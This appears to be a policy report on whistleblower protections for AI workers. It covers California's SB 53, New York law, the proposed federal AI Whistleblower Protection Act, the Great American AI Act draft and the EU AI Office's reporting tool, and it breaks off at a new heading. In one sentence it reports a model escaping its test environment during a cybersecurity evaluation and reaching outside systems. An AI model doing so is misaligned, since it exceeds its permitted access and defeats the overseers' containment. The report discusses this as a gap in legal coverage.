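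SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe it would be catastrophic. Some criticism of the threshold therefore goes too far. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization that investigated the bill's history, published a comparison in which SB 53 gives workers no protection before harm occurs. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the same outlet that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause, but the law does not require that proof. The employee must still estimate the damage before she reports, and her company's lawyers can argue later that a reasonable person would have expected only 30 casualties.

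### Three people who know about the same test

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which released a model despite tests showing it could help someone make a biological weapon, is a large frontier developer.

The safety researcher who ran the tests is clearly a covered employee. She can report the release to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She does not have to tell the company first. The company could respond that published papers contain similar instructions, which would mean there is no catastrophic risk as the act defines it. She should still win a retaliation claim if she reasonably believed there was such a risk.

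A product engineer who works on the chat interface reads the results in a shared document. She is probably not a covered employee, so her protection depends on what the company promised. If its framework ruled out releasing such a model, the release broke state law and she can report it under section 1102.5. But the company writes its own framework, and SB 53 does not set how strict it must be. If the framework allowed the release and the company described the risk honestly, she has no violation to report. Most employees of a developer with a weak framework therefore have fewer violations to report. Luskin notes that such employees may still have a public-policy claim if they are dismissed.

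Both sections cover only employees, so neither protects a contract tester who found the weakness. She can call the attorney general's hotline. SB 53 also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review hers. If the company cancels her contract because of the report, she has no retaliation claim under either section unless she can persuade a court that she was really an employee. According to LawAI, frontier companies frequently hire contractors for red-teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. The act's retaliation protections therefore exclude many of the people most likely to find a dangerous fault.

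Devin Kim might have tested these definitions if xAI had dismissed him a few months later. His warning that Grok could help people make biological weapons fits the act well, but his warning about ordinary bombs does not, because the list omits conventional explosives. It also omits discrimination and misinformation. xAI could also have argued that an engineer who built research tools was not responsible for managing safety risks.

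### How the bill lost its contractors

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Wiener that would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The San Francisco Public Press reports that they recommended protecting contractors and third parties too.

Early versions of SB 53 covered contractors and met little resistance. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* describes a bill that already required anonymous internal reporting, and notes that the committee had received no timely opposition. The bill still covered contractors when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it in July 2025, though its casualty threshold was higher then, at more than 100 people. A California Legislature floor analysis shows that the September 2 version also covered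 contractors.

By September 5 the bill no longer included contractors, and only covered employees had the right to report a danger that broke no law. The same Assembly committee's new analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among several changes made "to address opposition concerns." It notes that outside red-teamers and auditors would have no whistleblower protection as a result. Other changes eliminated independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the act from $10 million to $1 million.

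It is hard to establish who asked for this. Wiener's communications director said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office told the outlet it could not say who had made the edits. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that sponsored the bill, told the Assembly committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

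Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, defended the narrower coverage to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that if too many people had these protections, many more might use them unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. LawAI sees another advantage in limiting coverage to people who manage catastrophic risks, because their reports are likely to be better informed.

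The trade-secret argument is weak because the act protects reports only to government authorities and people inside the company. Reports by covered employees are also exempt from California's public records law, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows. A contractor who tests a model has already seen the information the company wants to protect. The argument about expertise is stronger, but it supports including expert contractors.

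The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thought even the amended bill went too far, and argued that the state should not rewrite whistleblower law for one industry. They preferred the existing rule because it depends on whether conduct is illegal, whereas researchers working on new technology may disagree about what is dangerous. This is a fair objection to any danger standard. But their letter also wrongly stated that Sarbanes-Oxley already protects employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health. That law covers only reports of certain frauds and breaches of securities rules.

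Other critics regretted the narrowing. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that the broadest possible definition of a whistleblower best protects workers and the public. Luskin calls the casualty and damage thresholds unprecedented in whistleblower law. Since 2012, federal law had protected auto workers who report safety defects, whether or not anyone broke a law, though Wiener described SB 53's protection for reporting lawful dangers as a "very bold new step." In November 2025 he said he had no plans to update the act.

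### The anonymous line inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report catastrophic risks and breaches of the act anonymously inside the company. Every month, it must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with anyone that report accuses of wrongdoing.

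Such a system would have been somewhat useful to Shane Jones at Microsoft, where he had no way to track his reports. Monthly updates would show a worker early whether the company was ignoring her. If it was, she could go to the attorney general. The quarterly reports would make it harder for directors to claim they had not known.

Much depends on how companies set up the system. LawAI notes that the act does not define "reasonable," so a company could route reports to its own lawyers, who represent the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of one. The act also does not bar the company from trying to identify the person who reported. If only 20 people can use the channel and three of them saw the test described in a report, a manager could easily work out who sent it.

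An employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause to believe it. A junior researcher who honestly misreads a test result and reports it anonymously has used the channel properly, but if her manager identifies her and fires her, she may have no claim under section 1107.1.

### What a covered employee can win

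SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test that California already applies under section 1102.5. A covered employee can also ask a judge for a temporary order during her case. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated SB 53's whistleblower protections, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage her colleagues from reporting. The order stays in force if the company appeals. For a worker on an H-1B visa, getting her job back within weeks could be worth more than damages several years later. But the order cannot stop a company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct, so many of these hearings would probably focus on the company's stated reason for the dismissal, as in OpenAI's dispute with its three safety researchers.

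The act provides for legal fees, but Luskin notes that it does not spell out back pay or other damages, set a deadline for suing, or forbid forced arbitration. LawAI nonetheless expects a successful worker to receive damages under the rest of the Labor Code. The state can separately fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten and a half minutes. The maximum fine for breaking the act's publishing and reporting rules is $1 million.

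SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, which are limited to reports to the recipients listed in the act. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes this more broadly, as a ban on confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly. But a researcher who posts her concerns online or gives them to a journalist has no protection under the act, even in an emergency. The act also does not mention equity, which OpenAI used as leverage in 2024. Canceling a covered employee's shares because of a report would probably be retaliation, but the act does not clearly stop a company from offering departing staff money for a promise not to criticize it publicly.

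### What happens to a report in Sacramento

A covered employee can use the whistleblower hotline that California's attorney general already ran for all industries. The attorney general must refer calls to the appropriate government authority and keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review. LawAI overlooks this rule when it criticizes the outside channels for having no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality, though the rule offers limited protection because it covers only the initial review.

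If a report shows that a large frontier developer has broken the act, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the publishing and reporting duties, according to the National Law Review, but a covered employee can sue over retaliation.

A report of a lawful catastrophic risk is much harder to act on. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The attorney general can pass the report to other officials, possibly including the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. That office is not among the recipients to whom a covered employee may report a lawful danger, so an employee who reports one there directly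 could lose her protection.

The act protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term, and both Luskin and LawAI doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress. Sarbanes-Oxley explicitly protects reports to them.

So the safety researcher in the example could follow every rule and keep her job, and the model could still stay on the market. LawAI recommends that the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services acquire technical expertise, which would at least help them judge whether she was right.

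California has not yet published a count of these reports. Starting on January 1, 2027, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires the attorney general to send the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies were behaving well, that workers were using the internal channel, or that few workers thought the law protected them.

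### New York's general statute

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects reports of illegal conduct and of any "substantial and specific danger" to the public. It doesn't set a minimum number of casualties or list the kinds of incident that count. LawAI notes that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. The statute also covers former employees and individual independent contractors who work in the employer's business and are not employers themselves.

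| Worker | California: the company broke SB 53 | California: catastrophic but lawful risk | New York: substantial and specific danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Product engineer | Protected | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Contract tester | Not protected | Not protected | Usually protected |

A worker who wins under section 740 can get her job back and recover lost pay and legal fees, plus punitive damages if the employer acted willfully, maliciously or wantonly. She has two years to sue. The statute explicitly protects reports to Congress and state legislatures as well as to agencies and the police. California's rule of proof is better for workers, because section 740 has no contributing-factor test and lets an employer defend itself by showing it acted on other grounds. New York also does not require companies to have an anonymous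 internal channel.

New York law requires an AI worker to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before she goes to a public body, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, and a reasonable belief either that reporting internally would lead to evidence being destroyed or that her supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it. A safety tester whose manager has seen the results and approved the release should qualify for an exception. A worker who only distrusts her manager might not, though SB 53 would let her go straight to California's attorney general if she were a covered employee there.

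The main limit of section 740 for this industry is geographic. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, and a New York statute does little for someone who works in San Francisco for a San Francisco company.

### An appeal to AI workers

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, publicly asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices that could put New Yorkers at risk. Her appeal was open to anyone with relevant inside knowledge and did not name a company or an investigation (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Clark described the state as "actively soliciting" complaints (*New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*, 2026).

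The attorney general's whistleblower portal is older than the appeal and accepts reports about any industry. *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"* describes how a worker can use it anonymously. She installs Tor, a browser that hides where a user is connecting from, and uploads her complaint and any files. She then receives a unique code that lets her and the office communicate. This is more useful than an anonymous letter because investigators can ask what a test measured or which document to request. But anonymity can make retaliation harder to prove, and if she has told nobody at work, she may not have met section 740's notice condition.

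James asked about unsafe practices as well as illegal ones, but for the most part she can act only against the illegal ones. Her office can pursue fraud, privacy violations and hacking, and can enforce a state law that requires companies to take reasonable care of personal data. From January 1, 2027, it can also enforce the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53. Fines for large frontier developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

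In November James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. It was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A separate office in the Department of Financial Services will register large developers and receive reports of critical safety incidents, which are due within 72 hours. Large developers will pay assessments to fund the state's oversight. James (2026), in *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, lists data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety among the new unit's subjects, so it may have to divide its attention between these and reports about catastrophic risks. Still, New York now invites AI workers' reports, has an anonymous way to receive them, and is hiring people to handle them, whereas California's SB 53 reports go to a general hotline.

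### What became of the RAISE Act's employee protections

The RAISE Act originally had a whistleblower section. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) describes the May 2025 version, which would have protected employees of large developers who told their employer or the attorney general about a "substantial risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Companies would have had to post notices of these rights and could have faced fines of up to $10,000 per employee for retaliation.

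The New York bill's section protecting employees and contractors appears to have been removed before the bill became law. In September 2025, the California Assembly committee still described the bill as including those protections. By December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, the San Francisco Public Press was reporting that New York would rely on its existing statute instead.

Workers probably lost little as a result. The proposed section had a higher casualty threshold than SB 53, while section 740 has none. Hochul had at one point proposed replacing the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. Copying California's whistleblower chapter too would have added a narrower rule than the one workers already had. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, anyone covered by section 740 will also be able to report breaches of the Act as violations of law. New York workers did lose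 the required notice about AI risks in particular, which matters because engineers are unlikely to use a right they don't know they have.

Illinois also had an AI whistleblower bill pending in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers*. Its frontier AI law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, but the state's general whistleblower statute already protects employees who report dangers that aren't illegal. The general whistleblower statutes in Illinois and New York cover every industry, so they would also be less vulnerable than SB 53 if Congress overrode state AI laws.

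## The federal proposal: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Workers in New York and Illinois can already claim protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but in California, where most of the leading AI developers are, only some safety staff can. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect AI workers in every state from retaliation for reporting dangers from AI, but it would not create a new channel for those reports.

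### What a worker could report

The bill covers "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations." An AI security vulnerability is any failure or lapse in security that could allow someone to acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Technology counts as emerging if it is comparable to or better than the state of the art at the time. An engineer who reported that a foreign intelligence service could copy her company's newest model would not have to show that anyone had tried. The definition might not cover a model that was two years old.

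An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger provision is the bill's main addition to existing law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose safety evaluation shows that its new model can carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds weak safeguards, misrepresents the results in public and releases the model. It is highly uncertain whether this breaks any law, so an employee who takes the results to a government agency may have no claim if the company fires her. The federal bill would probably protect her, but SB 53 probably would not, because its damage threshold is $1 billion and it excludes attacks that a person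 directs.

The Act's security definition covers the theft of a model but not a model that escapes on its own. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had foreseen this would have had to report it as a substantial and specific danger, which is harder to establish than a security lapse.

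### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer engaged in commerce, whatever its size. In the earlier example of a company that releases a model despite alarming weapons tests, the safety researcher, the product engineer and the contract tester could all qualify. The researcher is the only one of the three whom SB 53 clearly covers. Former workers need protection because a company can still harm them after they leave. The bill forbids blacklisting and discrimination in the terms of "post-employment," so a company would probably break the law if it canceled a former researcher's vested equity because she wrote to a senator.

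The bill would protect workers who report to the US attorney general, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect workers who report internally to a supervisor or to anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or fix the problem, and people who testify or assist in an official investigation. It would not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, so it would not have covered the "Right to Warn" letter.

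The list may also leave out the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body best equipped to check a report about a dangerous model. CAISI evaluates advanced models for the Commerce Department, but it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). If a worker sent CAISI her test results and lost her job, her employer could argue that she had told the wrong agency.

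### Complaints, courts and contracts

A worker who faced retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, under the airline-whistleblower procedure and contributing-factor test used in Sarbanes-Oxley cases. As in those cases, she could move to federal court if the department had not issued a final decision after 180 days. Either side could have a jury trial.

Under the bill, a worker could lose her claim by missing an early deadline. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, count the time limit among the bill's strengths because a worker generally has six years to bring a court case. But she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint. The airline law, whose rules the bill borrows, allows 90 days. An engineer who spent four months negotiating her severance could therefore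 lose her claim with more than five years apparently left to sue. Congress extended the same 90-day limit to 180 days for Sarbanes-Oxley, and could do so here with one sentence.

A worker who won would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The engineer in the earlier example lost $225,000 in salary and $700,000 in equity. Double back pay would give her $450,000, about half her total loss. If the court also compensated her for the equity, she would receive $1.15 million, more than she lost. The bill does not mention equity, so her lawyer could not promise her the larger amount.

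Workers could not waive these rights by contract, and employers could not require them to arbitrate before seeking relief. This would settle one of the doubts that OpenAI's exit papers created, since no agreement could take away a former employee's protection for reporting to the government. Under the bill, OpenAI could still have asked her to promise not to criticize it in public.

### How courts judge danger

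Congress introduced the "substantial and specific danger" standard in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 to protect federal employees. According to a Senate report on that law, the standard would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained that the agency was not doing enough for the environment.

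An AI researcher who wrote that her company was racing recklessly would be in much the same position as the environmental employee. If she wrote that a particular model had given usable instructions for making a pathogen in 12 of 100 tests, she would be closer to the nuclear engineer. The "Right to Warn" letter named no product or incident, so its signatories might have struggled to meet this standard even if they had sent it to a regulator.

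The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that has decided most of these cases, does not protect warnings it considers speculative. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), it ruled against a prison psychologist who had complained about a camp's arrangements for suicidal inmates. But the danger can be ordinary and limited in scale. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers. Two often patrolled a busy parkway that needed four, and accidents had increased. The Interior Department dismissed her in 2004. In 2008 the Federal Circuit held that the board reviewing her case should consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2010 the court ruled that her warning was protected, and she got her job back the following year.

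These factors suit some AI warnings better than others. A tester who finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm can point to a likely harm that could happen that day. A researcher who fears that a future model will escape human control can describe a terrible outcome but cannot say when it would happen or how likely it is. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths averages 10 deaths, probably more than a shortage of officers on one parkway would cause, yet a judge might still call it speculative. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. Test results would therefore matter a great deal, because they can turn a general fear into a claim about a specific system.

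### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Grassley's bill protects a report that someone failed to respond appropriately to a danger, whereas the federal employees' law protects a report of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues find no precedent for the bill's condition in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that nobody knows what an appropriate response is. An employer could cite almost any measure it had taken, however superficial, as a defense.

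This slightly overstates the burden, because the bill also protects someone who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation. She would have to prove only that she had good reason to think the response was inadequate, not that it actually was. Devin Kim's account fits the wording fairly well, since he says his supervisor rejected the safeguards he proposed.

The timing of a report may cause more trouble. Suppose a tester discovers on Monday that a model gives dangerous instructions, tells her manager that afternoon and loses her job on Tuesday. The company had not had a chance to respond when she made her report, so she may not have reported a failure to respond. She would have been safer waiting for her manager to ignore the problem and then complaining again. A colleague who reported a security lapse that Monday would not have this problem, because the definition of a security vulnerability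 does not depend on the company's response.

Companies that promptly fix faults found in testing have done nothing wrong, and Grassley's office may have included the phrase to spare them. They would need little such protection, because the bill would penalize companies only for retaliating, and a company that has dealt with a problem properly has little reason to punish the person who found it. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase, which would leave the standard that courts already know. The bill also lacks California's provision that a report can qualify even when reporting is part of the worker's job, so employers could still try the duty-speech argument against safety testers.

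### Protection without a recipient

The bill does not require anyone in government to read, investigate or reply to a worker's report. It neither creates an office to receive reports nor identifies the "appropriate regulatory official" for AI. It offers no rewards, and unlike the vehicle-safety law, it does not require agencies to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential.

The bill would have barred Microsoft from punishing Shane Jones for writing to his senators or the FTC, but it would not have solved his main problem, which was that none of the offices he contacted had to determine whether he was right about the image generator.

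Bullock and Arnold expect AI whistleblowers to be a key source of information for the government, and cite the success of the SEC's whistleblower program. But the SEC has a dedicated office, investigators and money for awards, and Grassley's bill would provide none of these for AI. Auto workers also gained whistleblower protection before they became eligible for awards, but they already had NHTSA to report to.

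Congress still has practical reasons to pass protection first. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill imposes no affirmative duties on companies, which need only refrain from retaliating. An office would need a budget, technical staff and a department to run it, and Congress could argue about those for years. In the meantime, protected workers could at least give congressional committees evidence that an office is needed.

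### Proposed amendments

The analysis by Gitau and colleagues comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps AI workers raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Both groups support the bill but want Congress to strengthen it. Besides deleting the phrase about responding, they propose these changes:

| Subject | The bill as introduced | Proposed change |
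|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Covers only employees and independent contractors | Cover anyone with access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement |
| Lawbreaking | Covers breaches of federal law | Add breaches of state AI laws |
| Colleagues | No express protection for helping another worker report, or for refusing an unlawful order | Protect both |
| Timing | No presumption of retaliation | Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report |
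| Equity | Not mentioned | Include it in double back pay |
| Visas | Not mentioned | Treat withdrawing sponsorship as retaliation, and let the worker stay while her case continues |
| Contracts | Cannot waive the worker's rights | Also forbid terms that discourage reports |
| Penalties | None beyond what the worker recovers | Fine companies and prosecute managers |
| Public disclosure | Not protected | Protect it if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent |

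The change for outside evaluators would address a weakness that is easy to miss because the bill covers contractors. Researchers at independent organizations often test a developer's model before release under an unpaid partnership with the developer. If one of them reported the developer to an agency, her own organization could not fire her for it. But the developer is not her employer, so it could cut off her access to the developer's models, and her organization might be unable to continue its work. AIWI and CARMA would extend the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence her work under a written contract.

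Equity would matter to almost everyone the bill is meant to help. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Courts disagree about when a dismissed worker can recover unvested shares. Naming equity in the statute would remove that doubt, though a judge would still have to value a private company's shares.

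The rule on contracts follows SEC Rule 21F-17, the basis of the KBR fine. For a similar rule to work in AI, Congress would have to assign an agency to look for agreements that discourage reporting, as the SEC does in securities.

Visa holders would get up to two years of work authorization and protection from removal, renewable while their complaints were pending. This proposal is modeled on the POWER Act, which is also only a bill. AIWI and CARMA also want the government to be able to seek a court order during a case. The Labor Department can already order reinstatement under the airline procedure, but only after a slow investigation.

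Their proposed fines could reach 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that would be $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum fine for retaliation. A manager who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. The bill mainly covers such disclosures, so the longer sentence could apply in a large share of cases. Gitau and colleagues expect prosecutors to use this power rarely and think it would mainly serve as a deterrent. The criminal penalties could also give AI companies a reason to fight a bill they have mostly not opposed.

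Federal employees can generally disclose a danger to the press unless a statute forbids it or the information is classified. Chambers spoke to a newspaper and won, and in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some overnight flights. Gitau and colleagues therefore concede more than they need to when they call it unprecedented in the United States to let employees take a disclosure directly to the public. AI companies have commercial secrets that a police force does not, which is a good reason for stricter conditions. The proposed amendment excludes classified information, but it does not clearly exclude technical details that could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

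### Objections to the bill

Employers could reasonably object that the danger standard is too vague. Judges have developed it mostly in cases about government work, and they would have little guidance on what a failed model test implies about real-world danger. A company might not learn for years whether a report qualified for protection. But this uncertainty harms employers little, because they can avoid it by not punishing the person who made the report. They can still dismiss her for other reasons if they have good evidence of them.

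The definition of AI is also broad. It includes machine learning and other techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task," and the bill applies to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. It could therefore cover a hospital that uses machine learning to schedule nurses or a bank that uses it to assess loans. The bill excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, but only from its definition of an "artificial system." Another part of the AI definition does not use that term, so the exclusion may have little effect.

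Because of this breadth, the bill would not go out of date as SB 53's computing threshold might, and it would cover an engineer who reported that a lending algorithm broke civil rights law. But it could also cover many ordinary workplace disputes in which someone happened to be using AI, and OSHA's shrinking whistleblower staff would have to sort these from warnings about dangerous models. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the Labor Department more investigators, or by limiting the danger provision to companies that develop AI or adapt it for high-risk uses.

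More protection would probably mean more litigation. Double back pay makes a claim more valuable, and an employer that wins still has to pay its lawyers. Under the airline procedure, the Labor Department can make a worker who files a frivolous complaint pay up to $1,000 toward the employer's legal fees, but that would cover very little of them. But the department dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley complaints under the same rules, so a worker with a weak claim is far from guaranteed a payment.

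The objection about leaks is more serious, because a whistleblower might disclose model weights or a dangerous technique. Bullock and Arnold answer that the bill protects only reports made to the government or inside the company, so it would not protect a disgruntled employee who gave secrets to a competitor or a journalist. But the government recipients include every member of Congress, and the bill does not require any of them to keep the information secret.

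Trade-secret law could also hurt an honest worker. The bill protects only a "lawful act," while the federal trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. A tester who gave an agency confidential results about a danger that broke no law might therefore face a trade-secret claim, and her employer could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and so unprotected. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to every confidential report the bill protects and requiring officials who receive such reports to keep them secure.

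### Support without a vote

The bill has unusually broad support. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. Senator Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written in support, including the National Whistleblower Center, Encode and The Signals Network. They addressed their letter to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, which has jurisdiction over the bill. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on his own bill. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since the bill was referred to Cassidy's committee on the day Grassley introduced it. It lists only one of that committee's 23 members as a cosponsor.

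In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists it as amendment 6115, one of more than 200 that senators submitted that day. The entry shows only that the two senators had filed the amendment, not that the Senate had debated or adopted it.

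The defense bill had changed considerably by December. The December 8 text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a forest-management bill and a water-projects bill, so lawmakers were willing to add measures with little connection to defense. It is still unconfirmed whether they included the whistleblower amendment.

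### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte has also worked with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. They released a discussion draft in June 2026 to invite comments before introducing a bill. Section 113 would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, much as in Grassley's bill.

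Unlike Grassley's bill, the draft would not protect a worker who reports a substantial and specific danger when no one has broken the law. Bullock calls this a serious defect. He also thinks section 113 would add little because state laws, including California's, already protect reports of lawbreaking. This is true for most employees, but California's general whistleblower law does not cover independent contractors or provide double back pay, so section 113 would still help some people.

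The draft would also give workers more violations to report. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for what they publish. Those standards would make it harder to satisfy the law with a weak framework than it is under SB 53, and licensed auditors would assess whether the framework was adequate. If a company released a model in breach of its framework, an employee could report a federal violation without having to prove that the danger was substantial.

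The draft would also strengthen CAISI, which could receive workers' reports. It would separate CAISI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, authorize $100 million a year for it and let it hire technical experts at higher salaries. CAISI would receive companies' reports of critical safety incidents and oversee the auditors. A worker's evidence about a model could then go to people able to evaluate it. Grassley's protection for reporting dangers would fit well with this part of the draft. Bullock reports that Trahan's office has signaled it may be willing to improve the whistleblower section.

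In exchange, the draft would override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model for three years. It makes exceptions for generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would also end the federal publishing and incident-reporting duties after three years unless Congress renewed them. Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law, so workers could use it alongside their state's protections.

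Most of the state protections described earlier should survive the draft. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, section 740 of New York's Labor Law and the Illinois whistleblower statute apply to every industry, and a claim under the public-policy exception is a common-law remedy. The draft would probably override SB 53's publishing duties, but section 1102.5 would still protect an employee who reported a breach of the federal duties that replaced them.

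SB 53's whistleblower chapter is harder to assess. It applies only to frontier developers, so a court would be unlikely to consider it a law of general applicability. California could argue that the chapter governs how companies treat their staff, not how they develop models. Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's practical effect, which may help California, because a company can obey a ban on retaliation without changing how it trains or tests models. But no existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so neither side could be sure of winning. If a court struck down the chapter, a safety researcher in San Francisco who reported a catastrophic but lawful risk would lose her state protection, and the draft as written would not replace it.

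## The European Union's reporting channel for AI

Grassley's bill would protect American AI workers without giving them an office to report to, while the European Union opened such an office before it could protect the workers who used it. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of large models, launched an online whistleblower tool on November 24, 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office launches Whistleblower Tool to report AI Act breaches*. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the world's first channel specializing in AI. AIWI advised on the tool's policies, so it has some stake in its success.

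### Sending a report

The tool is mainly for people with a professional connection to a company that makes a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Grok. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's list of eligible people, which includes current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. A freelance tester can therefore use the tool, although California's SB 53 does not cover her.

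A whistleblower can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, she gets a secure inbox where she can follow her report and answer questions without identifying herself, much as in New York's portal. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) states that the AI Office should confirm receipt within seven working days and tell her within 14 whether it has authority over the matter. It should report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI notes that three staff members receive all the reports and need her consent before giving identifying information to third parties.

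The tool accepts reports about banned practices, transparency, high-risk systems (those used in sensitive areas such as hiring) and general-purpose models, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. It covers finished AI products less fully than models. The AI Office mainly supervises products built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and products that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. An engineer at a small firm that sells hiring software built on another company's model would usually need to report to a national authority instead.

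### When a danger is also a breach

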